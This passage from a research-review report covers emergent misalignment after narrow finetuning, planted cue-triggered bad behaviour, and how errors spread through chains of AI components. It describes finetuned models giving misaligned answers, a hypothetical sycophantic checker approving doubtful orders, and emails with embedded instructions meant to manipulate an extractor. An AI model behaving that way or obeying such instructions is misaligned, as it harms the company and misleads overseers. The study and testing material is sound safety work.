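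The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also dropped nearly seven points on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen's low score may be due to its unusual design, because the adapters reached attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Changing the underlying model could therefore change the risk greatly, even if the company kept the same training data. Each combination had only one training run, so the results can't distinguish a model's general susceptibility from the effect of the random seed.

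A single misalignment rate also leaves out much of a model's behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of finetuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours measured differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

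### The format of the answer

Measured rates also depend on the required answer format (Dickson, 2025). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, finetuned on insecure code, on the same eight questions in plain text, in JSON and in a fixed template. A judge scored each answer for harmlessness from 0 to 100. The finetuned model averaged 90.5 in plain text, 97.5 in JSON and 90.6 with the template. Before finetuning, all three averages were above 99. On a question about how to make money quickly, the finetuned model scored 79.8 in plain text, 96.6 in JSON and 73.7 with the template.

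Many components answer in JSON, so a component may be less likely to show the problem than a chatbot built from the same weights. A test in the component's own format can therefore make the model look safer than it is. If the company later reuses the extractor's weights to write replies to suppliers, the old test results won't apply.

### Preventing the change during training

Nadaf looked for a cause inside the model. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Nadaf had the untrained model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description. Repeating this in four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, gave largely overlapping sets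 of directions in the activations, which together form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, and h is a list of activations, then

h − UUᵀh

is the same list with the persona component removed. Nadaf applied this at three layers throughout finetuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona component to a model without any finetuning had the opposite effect and raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

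The method also stopped the finetuned model from giving the bad advice it had been trained to give. Nobody wants that skill, but the method might damage a useful one in the same way. A harmless finetune kept all of its trained behaviour under the same treatment, but Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence because the scoring used the same alignment scale and would favour that outcome anyway. The experiment covers only one model.

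Repairs after training worked less well. Removing the component while the finished model generated text eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the weights failed. A developer who discovers the problem after training may do better to fix the data and retrain.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) also supports the idea of a shared cause. The researchers finetuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On questions outside those subjects, the copies gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The researchers then ranked the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to the change. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. This suggests that in a system of adapters on one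 shared model, components with quite different jobs could develop the same fault, a common-cause failure.

### Whether developers can foresee side effects

Zhang and colleagues tested whether activations recorded before finetuning predict how harmless a model's answer to each question will be afterwards. They ran each test question through the model, projected its activations onto 150 random directions, and used the squared projections in a linear regression. The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in scores. In the best case, the typical error on the 100-point scale was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for a forecast that always gives the average.

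This prediction is moderately accurate, but the researchers could make it only after testing the finetuned model on some of the questions. They fitted the regression to those scores and then predicted the model's scores on the rest. A developer who has tested a sample of questions could use the method to find which others deserve a closer look, but couldn't use it to predict in advance whether a new dataset will do any harm.

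Nadaf instead used the gradient of the first training step to predict how the model's preference for a misaligned answer would begin to change on each test question. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes that training later produced. But they mostly reflected how easily the preference moves on a given question under either dataset, so the method was much better at ranking questions than at telling harmful data from harmless data.

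*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting side effects before any training. The researchers finetuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure. A forecaster has to estimate the probability that a failure will increase by more than it does after harmless finetuning. When simply asked for a forecast, current models performed close to chance. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time.

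A more structured method did better. One model read a sample of the training data and reported any harmful patterns, and a second step scored how strongly and how broadly those patterns would push a model towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combined the two scores with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already showed it. On models and datasets not used in its training, it correctly predicted whether the failure would increase 69.7% of the time. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the case with the increase about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801).

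A developer using the method would get many false alarms, because only about 22% of the cases in the full test set were failures. If the method is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, about 39% of its warnings would be correct, and about 11% of the cases it cleared would still fail. That is accurate enough to decide which datasets to inspect first, but not to skip the tests after training.

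The forecasts also concern answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on those questions but showed little advantage in open conversation. The method relies mainly on the training data, because in these experiments the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. Domingues and colleagues found large differences between models, but their main datasets were all harmful, whereas Chen and colleagues also used harmless ones. A forecaster that can tell harmful data from harmless data may still miss that one model is far more susceptible than another.

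### Whether a narrow component ever meets such inputs

A company could reasonably reply that an extractor will never face these questions, because it only reads purchase emails and returns five fields. Code can also reject any output that isn't a valid record. Drexler's case for giving models narrow roles relies on limits like these. The higher harmlessness scores for JSON output give the argument some further support.

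But the company doesn't control everything that the extractor reads. The classifier may mistake a complaint for an order and pass it to the extractor. Emails also contain quoted messages and attachments from people outside the company, some of whom may want to manipulate the system. The extractor's test set probably includes few inputs like these.

Some inputs could bring out behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models to behave well on normal inputs and badly when a short cue came before the request. The bad behaviour almost never appeared without the cue. The researchers planted the cue on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary finetuning creates hidden triggers. They also found that models trained to have a malicious character, with no cue in the training, were easier to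 provoke with prompts that suited that character.

A format check can't catch a harmful output that is a valid record. If finetuning made the purchasing system's checker more sycophantic, the checker might approve doubtful orders whenever the email sounded confident, and every approval would be in the correct format. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies put a misaligned model inside a chain of components. They tested models mostly on direct questions, and many of the training sets were deliberately bad.

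The argument from narrowness is therefore strongest for a component that reads only structured data from trusted code and chooses from a short list of outputs. It is weaker for the extractor, which reads free text from strangers. The company can test the extractor on misrouted emails, unusual attachments and messages with embedded instructions, in the format it will use, and repeat the test after each retraining. If 3,000 such inputs produced no harmful output, the company could be 95% confident that the rate of harmful outputs is below 0.1%, but only for the mix of unfamiliar inputs it tested.

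## How component reliability combines in a chain

The purchasing company has four test scores of 95% and wants to know what share of requests will lead to the right order being placed. Multiplying the scores gives 81%. Probability theory supports multiplying, but the numbers to multiply are each component's success rate when all the earlier components have succeeded. These rates are not the same as the company's test scores, and the difference can be large.

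### The product rule

Let Sᵢ be the event that component i gives the right output for an email when its own input is correct. If no later component repairs an earlier error, the system places the right order only when all of these events happen. Since Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B | A], it follows that

Pr[S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ] = Pr[S₁] × Pr[S₂ | S₁] × … × Pr[Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁].

This equation holds however the components fail. Its second factor is the extractor's success rate on the emails that the classifier got right, but the company only knows the extractor's success rate on a test set. Using the test-set rate instead requires two assumptions. The first is that failures are independent, so an email that one component gets wrong is no more likely than any other to make the next component fail. The second is that the emails the system handles in use resemble those in the test set.

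Each factor measures how well a component performs when every earlier step has gone right. The company was therefore right to test the tool-call writer on correct fields if it only wants to know how often the whole chain works. But that test doesn't show what the writer does with a wrong field, which determines how errors spread. The checker's factor is the share of good tool calls it approves, which may differ from its overall accuracy. In some of the other 19% of requests, the checker will stop a bad order, which costs the company less than buying the wrong chairs.

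Suppose that each component fails on five emails out of 100. If all four fail on the same five, the system gets 95 right. If no two ever fail on the same email, it gets 80 right. In general, if component i fails with probability qᵢ, then

1 − (q₁ + … + qₙ) ≤ Pr[all succeed] ≤ 1 − max qᵢ,

where the lower bound is zero if the sum exceeds 1.

| Components, each 95% reliable | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
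|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The reliability calculated by assuming independent failures is close to the low end of the possible range, at least for short chains. For given component scores, shared weaknesses make a chain more reliable because the failures fall on fewer emails. But shared weaknesses do harm when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because a checker that does poorly on the same emails as the extractor will miss the extractor's errors on them.

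Overlap also affects how much the company gains by improving one component. With independent failures, raising the extractor from 95% to 99% raises the whole chain from 81% to 85%. If all four components fail on the same emails, improving the extractor doesn't help the chain, because the other three still fail on those emails.

Ten independent components each need a success rate of about 99.9% for the chain to reach 99%. At that rate, the chain reaches 99% even if the failures are not independent, because ten failure rates of 0.1% add up to only 1% when no two failures coincide. But each component would need about 3,000 consecutive successes in testing to establish with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99.9%.

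The company can drop the independence assumption with little extra work. It can measure the overlap directly by testing all four components on the same sample of emails instead of separate test sets. For each email, it would give every component the correct input, then count the emails that all four get right.

A shared sample won't help if it contains the wrong mix of emails. Suppose all four components have the classifier's accuracy, 99% on the company's form and 91% on free text, with independent failures within each group. On equal numbers of each, the chain is right 82% of the time, one point better than the simple product. If four in five real requests are free text, it is right only 74% of the time. This is below the 80% minimum in the table because each component's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 92.6%. The wrong mix of inputs causes an error of eight points here, compared with one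 point from assuming independence.

### When trying again helps

A retry helps when the failure is random and something in the system detects it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that ordinary code recognises a failure with probability d and never rejects a good output, and that the component may try once more. It then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

| Kind of failure | Failures detected | One component, one retry | Four components |
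|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All | 99.75% | 99% |
| Random | Half | 97.4% | 90% |
| Random | None | 95% | 81% |
| Same error every time | Any share | 95% | 81% |

When the code detects only half the failures, further retries add almost nothing. Even unlimited retries would leave the component's reliability at about 97.4%, because undetected errors have already passed to the next component. If the company could detect a failure only at the end and reran the whole chain once, the chain would reach 97% reliability, compared with 99% when the company checks and retries each step.

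These figures depend on how many failures are random, and the evidence from general agents is discouraging. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, has published the results of repeated runs on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian which found that in 83% of these sets of runs, every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore quite likely to fail it again.

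If four out of five failures in the purchasing components recurred on every attempt, perfect detection and one retry would raise the chain's reliability from 81% to only 85%. A retry can fix a recurring failure only if it differs from the first attempt. The code might add an error message, reword the request or call another model. Rewording can work, since Faghih and colleagues found that models answer some questions correctly only when they are worded in certain ways, but the company would benefit only if its code could identify the right answer.

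### Combined web tasks in 2023

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) tests whether success on separate tasks carries over to combinations of them. The separate tasks come from MiniWoB, a set of small simulated web pages with tasks such as ticking boxes or entering a password. The paper introduces CompWoB, a set of 50 combinations that put several of these tasks on one page, or occasionally on successive pages, and join their instructions with "and then". An agent succeeds only if it completes every part.

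Three of the agents used GPT-3.5 with elaborate prompts and worked examples. The other three were models of up to 3 billion parameters, finetuned on the separate tasks. None of the six was given examples of a complete combination. Each agent attempted every combination 100 times.

The 50 combinations contained two to eight tasks each, with an average of 2.66, and 33 of them had only two. Each prediction below is calculated by raising an agent's average score on separate tasks to the power of the number of tasks in each combination, then averaging the results.

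| Agents | Separate tasks | Predicted for combinations | Combinations | Combinations, instruction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, average of three | 94.0% | 85% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Finetuned, average of three | 85.4% | 67% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++, the best finetuned model | 95.2% | 88% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

The finetuned models came much closer to the prediction, but the prediction was too low for them. Furuta and colleagues mostly combined easy tasks, which HTML-T5++ got right almost every time individually, so the product rule should have given a success rate close to 100%. Even on the 20 pairs made only of easy tasks, HTML-T5++ succeeded 73.9% of the time.

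How the failures overlap can't explain this. If a model completes each of two tasks at least 96% of the time, it must complete both at least 92% of the time, provided that it handles each as well as it did alone. The agents evidently handled the tasks less well when they were combined. A combined page contained more elements and a longer instruction than anything in the training data, so the inputs no longer resembled those in the single-task tests. In the failed runs that Furuta and colleagues examined, prompted agents often skipped a step, typed where they should have clicked or referred to a page element that didn't exist.

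The number of tasks in a combination predicted its difficulty poorly. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the success rate of RCI, a prompted agent that criticises and revises its own plan, from 28.7% to 56.0% across all combinations. With GPT-4, it completed 71.5% of the easy pairs, 57.0% of the triples and 58.4% of the combinations of four to eight tasks. If its success rate per task had stayed the same as in the pairs, it would have completed about 38% of the longest group. It completed 11.6% of the five combinations in which the page changed partway through, although most of these contained two or three tasks. HTML-T5++ completed 69.8% of them.

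Multiplying the separate scores gave a rough ranking of the 50 combinations, with the product correlating at 0.69 with the agents' average success rate. Agents succeeded less often when instructions were longer or pages were more deeply nested. A developer could have used the product to guess which combinations would be hardest, but not to forecast how often the agents would complete them.

The reversed instructions changed only the wording of the tasks. In "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button", for example, the agent still has to click "yes" first. The finetuned models lost 43% of their successes and the prompted agents lost 28%. RCI with GPT-4 fell from 56.0% to 43.5%, but still beat every finetuned model on these instructions. The examples of separate tasks had all listed actions in the order the agent should take them, and the finetuned models had probably learned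 to rely on that order. Gu and colleagues found a similar reliance on familiar command names in agents finetuned on trajectories.

These models are very old, and their scores don't show how current models would perform. Each agent was also a single model doing several jobs in a row, while a chain of components gives each job to a different model. This may help the purchasing system, because its extractor never sees the tool-call writer's instructions, so its input can stay close to its training data however long the chain becomes. The difficulty then falls on whichever component divides the work, which has to recognise, for example, that "order the chairs, after cancelling the desks" means the cancellation comes first.

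### Replacing one model in a working system

Mangal and colleagues at IBM built a coalition of off-the-shelf models and tried two different models as the planner, leaving the models for the other jobs unchanged. Their results show what can happen when a developer replaces one part of a chain. They also scored three models that each did every job alone: two finetuned models and the untuned Vicuna-13B, which was the base for the larger of the two. The product below is the planning score multiplied by the parameter-filling score.

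| System | Planning | Filling in parameters | Product | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, Mistral as planner | 75.7% | 61.3% | 46% | 58.6% |
| Coalition, Llama 2 70B as planner | 69.3% | 55.3% | 38% | 49.1% |
| Finetuned model, 13 billion weights | 85.4% | 57.3% | 49% | 48.2% |
| Finetuned model, 7 billion weights | 82.6% | 54.1% | 45% | 45.6% |
| Vicuna-13B, not finetuned | 64.5% | 48.4% | 31% | 13.2% |

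Replacing Mistral with Llama 2 as the planner lowered the planning score by 6.4 points and the score for the whole procedure by 9.5. If the rest of the chain had worked as well as before, the score for the whole procedure would have fallen by about five points. But the score for filling in parameters also fell by six points, even though Mixtral did that job in both systems. The extra loss may be due to chance, since with only 114 test cases each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, or Mixtral may have done worse with Llama 2's plans.

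The product of the component scores matched the result for both finetuned models to within a point, but it was about 11 or 12 points too low for the coalitions and 18 points too high for Vicuna. One likely reason for the low predictions is that Mangal and colleagues scored how well parameters were filled in inside the running system. If so, a bad plan lowered both the planning score and the parameter score, and multiplying them counted the same failure twice. To multiply scores, a developer has to test each component either on correct inputs or only on the cases where the earlier components succeeded.

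Vicuna's result has a different cause, because its whole-procedure score is almost the lowest that its two part scores allow. Either its two kinds of failure almost never occurred together or, more plausibly, something that neither part score measures went wrong, such as the format of its output. Finetuning for tool use raised the 13-billion-weight model's score by 21 points on planning and 9 on parameters, but by 35 on the whole procedure. A developer who had only the part scores would have expected a gain of about 18 points and underestimated the benefit of finetuning.

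A developer who trains several components together on the final result can get a similar benefit, but the components' separate scores may then no longer predict how well the system works. Suppose the extractor learns to report quantities in packs of ten and the tool-call writer learns to multiply by ten. The orders are right, although the extractor fails all its tests and the product rule gives a predicted success rate of zero. If the company later replaces the extractor with one that reports quantities correctly, every order will be ten times too large. Components trained separately against a fixed format are easier to replace, provided the new copy keeps to the format. Even a change of seed can make a copy depart from it, as happened with the Greek-language copies that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained.

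### Long tasks as chains of steps

A single agent working through a long task also depends on a chain of steps, even if nobody has divided the task into parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises such agents by their time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

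Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the product rule with many small, equal and independent steps. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The longest task an agent can complete with success rate p, called its horizon, is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5, where T₅₀ is the horizon for a 50% success rate. The horizon for an 80% success rate is 32% of T₅₀, for 90% it is about 15%, and for 99% it is about 1.4%.

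The model roughly fitted the agents of early 2025. METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, where the model predicts 19. Ord thought this was close enough given the noise in the data, and took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would allow. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

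Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit a constant failure rate. METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. The 50% estimate was uncertain because the test contained few long tasks. METR (2026) later expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

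Hamilton (2026) let the failure rate change during a task by fitting a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ],

where s sets the time scale. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. All the AI models had a κ below 1, and the strongest ones ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9. For humans it was about 0.37. Hamilton inferred that agents become less likely to fail the longer they survive, and that humans improve in this way even more.

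This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that failure rates systematically fall during a task. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other models' in Hamilton's fit, because the unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons seemed to imply a lower κ. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 15% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 9%, which requires a κ of about 0.48.

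### What uneven difficulty does to the model

A falling curve of this kind can occur even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but the rate differs between tasks. On 40% of tasks, its chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of task length, and on the other 60% it halves with every 18 hours. Its average success rate is then 80% at about 28 minutes and 50% at about 4 hours 46 minutes, close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The average failure rate seems to fall because the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier group.

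Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao worked out how far it extends. METR's fitted curves are compatible with a failure rate that stays constant during each task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which it easily is for Claude Opus 4.5. They are also compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty, so more data of the same kind could not show which is correct.

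Zhao shows that repeated runs can help predict success on longer tasks. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ, a run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. This holds for every λ, and so for the average over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The equivalent single task is more than twice as long if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

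In METR's data, the typical factor for the strongest models was about 1.3 in the original release and 1.4 in the expanded one. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above two, so Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five strongest models in the original release, the intervals from runs launched at different times all lay below two, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. The evidence was weaker in the expanded release, where three of the five models Zhao could test the same way had intervals below two. None of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human participants.

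A low factor could mean either that errors accumulate as an agent works or that human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths. The result also depends on assumptions that Zhao could not check, including that separate runs of one task don't fail for a shared reason such as a server fault. Zhao, the preprint's only author, discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though the argument about doubling is easy to verify by hand.

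*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A component that receives only five fields from the extractor lacks the full history that gives a single agent a chance to notice an early error. A chain of narrow components may therefore behave more like Ord's original model than a single agent does.

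For a business process, these models are weakest at forecasting high reliability. Three curves can fit METR's 50% and 80% figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and still give very different 99% horizons: about two and a half seconds for a Weibull curve, seven seconds for METR's type of curve, and one minute for the mixture of two constant rates. A single constant rate based on the 50% figure would give about four minutes. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", so a company whose steps each take a person a minute or two has to measure success on those steps directly.

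## Predicting how errors spread from tests of single components

The product rule gives the chance that every step goes right, but it doesn't predict what happens after one goes wrong. If the purchasing company's extractor changes an order from 10 chairs to 12, the later models may copy the 12, restore the 10 from the original email, or add another mistake. Several research groups have tried to measure these responses and combine the measurements into a forecast for the whole system.

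### Correction and corruption

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, describes the effect of an added model call with two rates. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that the call makes right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a share p₀ of the answers are right before the call, the share afterwards is

p₁ = p₀(1 − γ) + (1 − p₀)c.

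Suppose the company adds a model that rewrites the extractor's records, correcting 60% of the wrong ones and spoiling 4% of the right ones. If the extractor is right 75% of the time, the new model raises accuracy to 87%. If the extractor is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls to 94.2%, because there are more right records to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. At 95%, even a model that corrected every error would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than about 5.3% of the right records.

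Both rates depend heavily on which model passes work to which. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading Mistral's worked solution to each. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

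Extra input can also change the corruption rate. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when it also received material written by Mistral. A company that measures how a component handles one upstream model's output therefore can't assume the rates will stay the same if it replaces that model.

If two calls follow each other, their rates can be combined. An answer that starts out wrong ends up right with probability

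c₁(1 − γ₂) + (1 − c₁)c₂,

where the first term covers answers that the first call corrects and the second call leaves alone, and the second term covers those that only the second call corrects. This assumes that all wrong answers are alike to the second call. In practice, a checker may spot a missing quantity more easily than a plausible wrong supplier.

Reitich tested the assumption on two successive calls, estimating the rates on 1,200 problems and predicting the accuracy on 600 new ones. The problems were of six kinds, with 100 of each in the new set. When each call was given the same pair of rates for every problem, the forecast was 12 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high for the most deeply nested arithmetic. It was 4 to 7 points too low for the other four kinds, so the errors nearly cancelled and the overall forecast was off by less than one point. Such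 a forecast can therefore look accurate on the test set but fail when the mix of problems changes. Using separate rates for each kind reduced the largest error to about six points.

### Testing components in pairs

Two research teams have extended this idea to choosing a model for each stage of a workflow. *Atlas* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) sorts each stage's output into four levels of quality instead of just right and wrong. For each pair of models that could run in consecutive stages, it measures how often an input at one level leads to an output at another, which gives a table of probabilities. Multiplying the tables along the workflow gives the expected quality of the final answer.

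They tested this on workflows that retrieve passages, rank them and write an answer, some with a router that chooses between models or a loop that revises the answer. Each workflow had 60 to 216 possible configurations. The table below gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured quality, where 1 means that the predicted and measured rankings were identical.

| Workflow | Product of benchmark scores | Product of scores from the workflow's own data | Combined tables |
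|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, rank, answer | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| With a router | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| With a revision loop | −0.37 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| With both | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

The simple product failed partly because it used benchmark scores that had little to do with the task. Scores from the workflow's own data gave better predictions, but the combined tables, which also record how each model responds to poor input, were much more accurate. The tables' average error was between 0.04 and 0.10 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and it was smallest for the workflow with neither a router nor a loop.

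Liakopoulos and Yadwadkar (2026), in *DAGGER*, use a single correction factor for each connection. Let αᵢ be model i's accuracy on correct input. The factor fᵢⱼ is model j's accuracy on model i's actual output, divided by αⱼ. The estimate for a chain of three is

α₁ × f₁₂ × α₂ × f₂₃ × α₃.

On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the factor f was 0.91 when Qwen passed its output to Mistral and 0.72 when Mistral passed its output to Qwen. By definition, f₁₂α₂ is the second model's accuracy on the first model's real outputs. Multiplying it by α₁ therefore seems to count the first model's errors twice, so the published accuracy may depend on how the researchers measured f. The same double counting probably affected Mangal and colleagues' scores.

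They compared estimates with measurements for all 27 ways of assigning three models to a workflow's jobs, on three datasets. The estimates' median error was 3.8 percentage points for a simple chain, 5.3 for a workflow with parallel branches and 7.8 for a more complicated graph. The chains they chose using the estimates ranked first of the 27 on one dataset, second on another and 14th on the third.

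A method that ran a third of the complete workflows and estimated the rest statistically had a median error of 3.9 points on the ones it hadn't run, compared with 6.8 overall for Liakopoulos and Yadwadkar's method. But the first method took about ten times as much computing. A company with only a few candidate systems will probably do better to run them all. Testing pairs makes more sense when there are many systems, since four stages with ten candidate models each give 10,000 systems but only 300 pairs of models in neighbouring stages.

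### REPA, step by step

REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) goes further and models how an error moves through each component. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) start by running the same case twice. The first run is normal. The second is identical except that another model inserts an error, such as a wrong date, into the input.

An observer model then compares the two runs at each component. It scores how much the component's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, on four channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task. For component v, let fᵥ be the list of changes that could reach it, from the inserted error and from earlier components' outputs. Let xᵥ be the change in its complete input and yᵥ the change in its output. REPA assumes that

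xᵥ = Aᵥfᵥ and yᵥ = Mᵥxᵥ,

apart from some unexplained remainder. The map Aᵥ describes how the separate changes combine into one input, and Mᵥ describes how the component responds to that input. Both are matrices, so a factual error in the input can also predict, for example, a less relevant output.

The researchers estimate each map by regression on the paired runs. For M, they look for the non-negative entries that minimise

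Σ‖y − Mx‖² + 0.1‖M‖²,

where the last term discourages large coefficients. They fit A in the same way. To predict a new case, they measure only the inserted change z and work through the components in order, using each predicted output to predict the next input. This amounts to multiplying the maps along each path through the workflow and adding the results for all the paths.

An invented example with a single channel shows how this works. Suppose the extractor reads an email and passes its record to the tool-call writer, which the company also allows to read the email. If B₁ and B₂ are the parts of A₁ and A₂ that apply to the email, and P₂ is the part of A₂ that applies to the extractor's record, the predicted change in the final tool call is

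y₂ = M₂(P₂M₁B₁ + B₂)z.

Let B₁ = 1, M₁ = 0.5, P₂ = 0.9, B₂ = 0.3 and M₂ = 1.2, and let the inserted change z be 0.8. If the error is only in the extractor's copy of the email, the term B₂ drops out.

| Predicted change | Error in the extractor's copy only | Error in both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor's input | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Extractor's output | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tool-call writer's input | 0.36 | 0.60 |
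| Tool-call writer's output | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The extractor reduces the change because M₁ is below 1, and the tool-call writer amplifies it because M₂ is above 1. If a better extractor removed the error completely, M₁ would be 0. The final change would then be zero in the first case but still 0.29 in the second, because there the error also reaches the tool-call writer through the email.

The linear maps simplify how real components behave. They imply that halving an input change halves the output change, but a component that reads a wrong quantity will often either copy it exactly or correct it completely. The coefficients also can't be negative, so the model can't represent one change cancelling another. And if nothing is inserted, REPA predicts no change, although two runs on the same input can still differ.

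### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion weights, in six workflows, including a simple chain, parallel voting, a debate and a mesh. They used HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. They fitted the method on one set of questions and tested it on another.

They measured each system's susceptibility, which is the total size of the changes in its final answers divided by a measure of the size of the inserted changes. They then compared the predicted and measured susceptibilities across conditions that differed in workflow, type of error and place of insertion. The alternative, direct regression, uses a single matrix to predict the final change from the inserted one and ignores the components between them.

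| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA is much better than direct regression at ranking conditions by how strongly they respond to errors, with an average correlation of 0.84 against 0.47. But it was barely better at predicting the size of the change, and an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large when the changes are scored from 0 to 1. An engineer could use REPA to choose which parts of a system to examine first, but not to set a precise limit on how far an error will spread.

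The comparison with direct regression may also exaggerate the value of modelling the components. According to the paper's appendix, direct regression pools cases where every component receives the error with cases where only one does, without distinguishing them. REPA does distinguish them, and the difference is large. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in one component's input. A fairer test would compare REPA with a direct regression fitted separately for each place where the error was inserted.

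The observer is another possible source of bias. In the prediction tests, it was told the type of inserted error but instructed not to treat this as evidence. If this information influenced it anyway, it may have given inputs and outputs scores that were too similar. Yu and colleagues later compared the observer with two other models and found good agreement on factual errors and weaker agreement on hallucination. They acknowledge that this check used a different scoring method and doesn't validate the earlier scores.

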